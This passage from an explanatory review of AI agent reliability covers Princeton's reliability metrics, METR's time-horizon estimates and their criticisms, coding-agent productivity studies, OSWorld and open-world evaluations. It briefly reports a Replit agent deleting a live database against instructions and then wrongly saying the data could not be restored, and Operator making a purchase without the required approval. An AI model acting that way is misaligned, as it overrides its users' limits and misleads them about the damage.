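| | Prompt | Accuracy kept when the instructions are reworded | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Higher confidence on successes than on failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
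| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| | Harm severity | Mildness of the violations that occur | 0.39 | 0.88 |

The overall index is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

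Accuracy ranged from 17% to 80% across the agents, and the index from 0.69 to 0.87. Over 24 months of releases, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its consistency as 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

Progress was also uneven across the metrics. Newer models were much better calibrated and broke fewer rules, although incorrect charges and refunds remained their most common violation. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Agents coped better with broken tools than with reworded instructions, the reverse of what one might expect. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they know more ways to approach a task.

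None of the twelve metrics directly measures how often an agent notices and fixes its own mistakes, and the compounding argument depends on that rate. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the same four dimensions but adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory.

The final figures for outcome consistency differ from those in the February preprint, partly because four readers spotted an error in the formula. If an agent succeeds on four of five attempts, its success rate is 0.8 and the variance of its results is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The corrected formula divides this by 0.25, the largest variance that pass-or-fail results can have, and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 0.36, or (2 × 0.8 − 1)².

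For a task with four successes in five runs, the old formula divided 0.20, an estimate of population variance from a sample, by 0.16. Subtracting the result from 1 gave −0.25, which the software set to 0. Any task without five identical outcomes therefore scored 0, whether the agent had succeeded four times or three. Under the new formula, three successes score 0.04. The best agent scores 0.87, as it would if four-fifths of its tasks had five identical outcomes and the rest split four to one.

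The team also added newer models and fixed the leaks of GAIA answers before publishing the final results. Its main conclusion still held after all three changes.

### Objections and the nines threshold

An agent that fails every time has a success rate of zero and an outcome consistency of 1. The least accurate agent in the study, at 17%, scored 0.80 on outcome consistency, above GPT-5.5's 0.71. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separated consistency from accuracy. They argue that an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to debug and contain than one that fails unpredictably, and they want developers to publish reliability alongside accuracy.

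The reply justifies the metric as a description of behaviour, but comparisons over time remain a problem. If an agent improves from no successes in five attempts at a task to three, its score on that task falls from 1 to 0.04, though most users would prefer the newer agent. Consistency may have stayed flat partly because models have begun to solve tasks they used to fail.

The rise in the index is also difficult to compare with the rise in accuracy, because the two use different scales. Accuracy can start near zero, while even the worst agent scored 0.69 on the index. The least and most reliable agents differ by 58 points in accuracy and 18 in reliability. The two improvements are much closer when measured as reductions in the shortfall from a perfect score: the most reliable agent's failure rate is 70% lower than the least reliable agent's, and its shortfall in reliability is 58% lower.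 In Normal Tech's February post, the group accepted that its choice of metrics was partly subjective. It said that it had based them on established engineering practice and fixed the list before running the experiments, so that its expectations could not influence the choice. This guards against picking convenient metrics, but it does not make the two scales comparable.

The index also depends on accuracy more than the group intended. The Brier score penalises the squared gap between an agent's confidence and the outcome. If an agent reported 90% confidence on every task, its score would rise from 0.35 to 0.83 as its accuracy rose from 20% to 80%, even if it got no better at recognising its failures. Differences in the Brier score account for about three-quarters of the gap in the index between the least and most reliable agents, which suggests that agents progressed even less on the other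 components than on the index overall.

The February post itself raised another objection, that on a straight-line projection of the trend at the time, agents would reach full reliability in about three years. The group rejected the projection because they expected each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before, with the step from 90% to 99% taking about as much work as the step from 99% to 99.9%. The assumption is reasonable for engineering, but it does not by itself imply slow progress. If developers halved the failure rate every year, each tenfold cut would take about 3.3 years, and an agent that now succeeds 90% of the time would reach 99.9% in under seven years and 99.999% in about thirteen.

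The group's threshold for unattended work where mistakes are serious ranges from three nines (99.9%) to five nines (99.999%). It had to set one because a sufficiently accurate agent might not need to be reliable in any other sense. If only one task in 100,000 goes wrong, it may hardly matter that nobody can predict which. An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day fails ten times a day at 99% accuracy, once a day at 99.9%, and once every hundred days at 99.999%. The group did not derive the range from any particular use, and the right figure must depend on how serious a failure is. The threshold does not apply to augmentation, where a person checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues say coding assistants became popular in this role despite their imperfect reliability.

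The group's forecast that agents are "not on track" for this threshold is hard to test with its own benchmarks. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks (three nines), a tester needs about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. Five nines would require about 300,000. The τ-bench part of the study had 130 ordinary runs per agent. The tests also used only one scaffold per benchmark and did not include products such as Claude Code. The best average accuracy was 80%, so the agents in the study were far from three nines, but two benchmarks cannot show how quickly commercial agents are approaching it on the tasks companies give them.

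## Task length and deployed agents since 2025

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks agents' progress by their time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. In March 2025 the longest horizon of any public model was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

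### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task, and falls back on expert estimates where it has no reliable times. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the last step, which is to fit a logistic curve to the results. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve can take this form:

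P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *T*)^*b*)

Here *T* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

A 27-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes a person, and does not mean that an agent can work alone for 27 hours. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who knows the code would often need less time.

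When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, it found that horizons had doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. Growth then sped up enough to surprise METR's Ajeya Cotra, who had debated Narayanan in 2025. In January 2026, when the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, she forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, close to her January forecast, although it was measured on different tasks. Growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than the fitted rate.

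### Criticisms of the tasks and the human baselines

The estimates for individual models are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, because the older task set had few tasks long enough to challenge it. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable, which is one reason the harder tasks in the November update matter.

The shape of the curve also affects the estimated horizons. METR (2026) calculated that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve. In this fit, tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour, but difficulty rose steadily with length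 outside that range. Difficulty therefore increased much less between three and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and five hours, although both are tenfold increases in length.

METR's human baselines leave out failed attempts, and most of the longer tasks have only estimated times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, found that counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation. It could still be wrong if METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

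The hardest criticism to answer is that METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work. They are self-contained, and software can grade nearly all of them. AI companies train their models heavily on such problems, so the horizon may overstate what agents can do elsewhere. One of the original METR paper's main authors, writing for METR, accepted much of this. He reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that on the software benchmark SWE-Lancer, the price of a job did not predict whether a model could do it. He still stood by the long-run trend on software and research tasks.

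METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the move to such tasks and said the results did not surprise him.

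### What a 50% horizon implies about reliability

METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which a buyer who needs an agent to succeed 99% of the time would want. Measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task length, while the entire older set has around 230. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors, because if 2% were broken, no agent could score above 98% and every agent's 99% horizon would be zero.

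METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons because those two have grown in step. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since both horizons come from one curve with only two adjustable parameters and are therefore not independent measurements.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert between levels of reliability, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time, and any failure is fatal. This is the compounding-error argument with minutes in place of model calls. The chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance whose half-life is the 50% horizon:

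P(success) = 2^(−*t* / *T*)

Under Ord's model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. METR's 2025 data did not quite fit, because the 80% horizons were about a fifth of the 50% horizons. The table applies Ord's model to a horizon of 27 hours, alongside a logistic curve with METR's fivefold gap.

| Chance of success | Task length, constant failure rate | Task length, logistic curve with a fivefold gap |
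|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 32 seconds |

The choice of curve matters more as the required reliability rises. The fivefold gap does not refute Ord's model, because METR's alternative curves, at their most favourable, would reduce a gap of that size to less than twofold.

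If the failure rate is constant, adding a nine of reliability at a fixed task length requires a horizon ten times as long, which takes 3.3 doublings, or about 12 months at the current pace (14 on the logistic curve). An agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete a one-hour task 97.5% of the time. At the current pace, agents would reach 99.9%, the lower end of the Princeton group's threshold for unattended high-stakes work, in about 17 months, and 99.999% in about three and a half years. This is faster than the group's "not on track" suggests, but the 99.999% figure assumes a 50% horizon of 69,000 hours, or some 35 years of full-time work. Nobody can test an agent on a task that long, and it is hard to say what such a task would be.

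There is also direct evidence that failures are not random. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all six attempts on only about 2% of them. A large part of the 50% failure rate therefore came from tasks that GPT-5 could not do at all. A company that could identify these tasks in advance would get much better reliability than the conversion implies. How much better is unclear, because an agent with a true success rate of only 61% on a task still has about a 5% chance of succeeding six times in a row.

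### Coding agents at work

Coding agents spread quickly from 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code and OpenAI released its Codex agent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. The company said it had achieved its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

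Researchers have struggled to keep controlled studies of productivity up to date. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. AI slowed them down by 19%, a result also reported in *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, but the developers believed it had sped them up. In a second trial, which used tools from late 2025, developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Many developers also withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit.

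A newer design avoids that problem by giving everyone AI. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures the gain from a better model on one well-defined task, so it does not show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

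Maintainers accept more agent-written code when a developer has filtered it first. Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, examined 567 code changes that developers had made with Claude Code and submitted to 157 open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of them, and a little over half of the accepted changes needed no revision. In another study, maintainers reviewed agents' solutions that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench but that no developer had filtered. They rejected half for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

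AI companies' internal records show the same dependence on people. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a safety report on its newest model, concluded that AI was automating some parts of AI research but not significantly speeding up the research overall. The news site Decrypt reported that AI was by then writing most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

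In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up to the September post, gave figures for the company's own agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. Some researchers were spending as much as $23,000 a day on agents.

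The writer Ramez Naam used these disclosures to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that METR's chart misleads people about real work. He extrapolated the chart from models' scores on other benchmarks and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. He calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would put the internal 80% horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

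Part of that gap comes from Naam's extrapolation, since METR itself found 27 hours only at a 50% success rate. An 80% horizon of five to nine hours, as in the table above, would still be some 27 to 43 times OpenAI's figure. Messier work probably explains much of the remaining difference, but impossible requests also lower an 80% horizon. If a fifth of the requests were impossible, the horizon would be zero however good the agent was.

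Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six of the newest models tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard the group expects of its employees.

Failures can also do far more harm than a rejected code change. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with the coding company Replit's agent. He had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones. This limits the damage from an agent's mistakes but does not make them less likely.

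### Computer use

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses websites by looking at the screen and controlling a mouse and keyboard. The following month Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, asked it to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees, without asking him. OpenAI had designed it to get the user's approval before any purchase and acknowledged that the safeguard had failed. Under the 2026 reliability metrics, this was a compliance failure, but Operator would have passed a test that checked only whether the eggs arrived.

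Average scores have risen quickly since then. OSWorld is a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. People complete about 72% of them. The model behind Operator scored 38.1%. OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT's agent mode in the summer of 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed the human baseline with 75.0% on a corrected version of the benchmark, and GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% in April.

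METR's estimate that computer-use horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than software horizons predates these models, so the gap may have narrowed. The human baseline is a modest standard for reliability. Students who did not know the software well set it, and few people who book travel or file expenses every week fail a quarter of the time. An agent that scores 78.7% still fails more than one task in five, and OSWorld's score does not distinguish a harmless failure from an unwanted purchase.

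### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor, Narayanan and their collaborators responded to the limits of benchmarks with what they call open-world evaluations, which test agents on one or a few long real-world tasks. Evaluators judge an agent by reading what it did, not by an automatic score. The tests can include obstacles that benchmark builders usually remove, such as a website's sign-up process or a human reviewer's decision. The group runs these evaluations under the name CRUX.

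In the first experiment, in April 2026, the group asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one manual intervention, which the group considered avoidable. Writing a simple app was no longer remarkable by then, but publishing one also meant dealing with Apple's developer accounts, forms and review process. The group's earlier remarks about unreliable agents gave readers little reason to expect that an agent could do this with so little help.

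The second experiment, in July 2026, gave two agents open-ended AI research to do. Both managed the engineering and each produced a paper, but the original authors rejected both papers. The result resembles METR's findings on judgement, since the agents could run the experiments but did not turn them into research that experts would accept. The task also went well beyond CORE-Bench, in which agents only had to reproduce existing results.

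The samples are too small to give success rates. Even if the app counts as a full success, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true rate as low as 5%, and two rejections in two attempts are compatible with an acceptance rate as high as 78%. The app experiment shows capability, but measuring reliability would require many repetitions. The evaluators' expectations could also affect which tasks they choose and how they read the logs, and Kapoor and Narayanan have public forecasts at stake. This is less of a concern for the app's publication in the App Store, because Apple made that decision.
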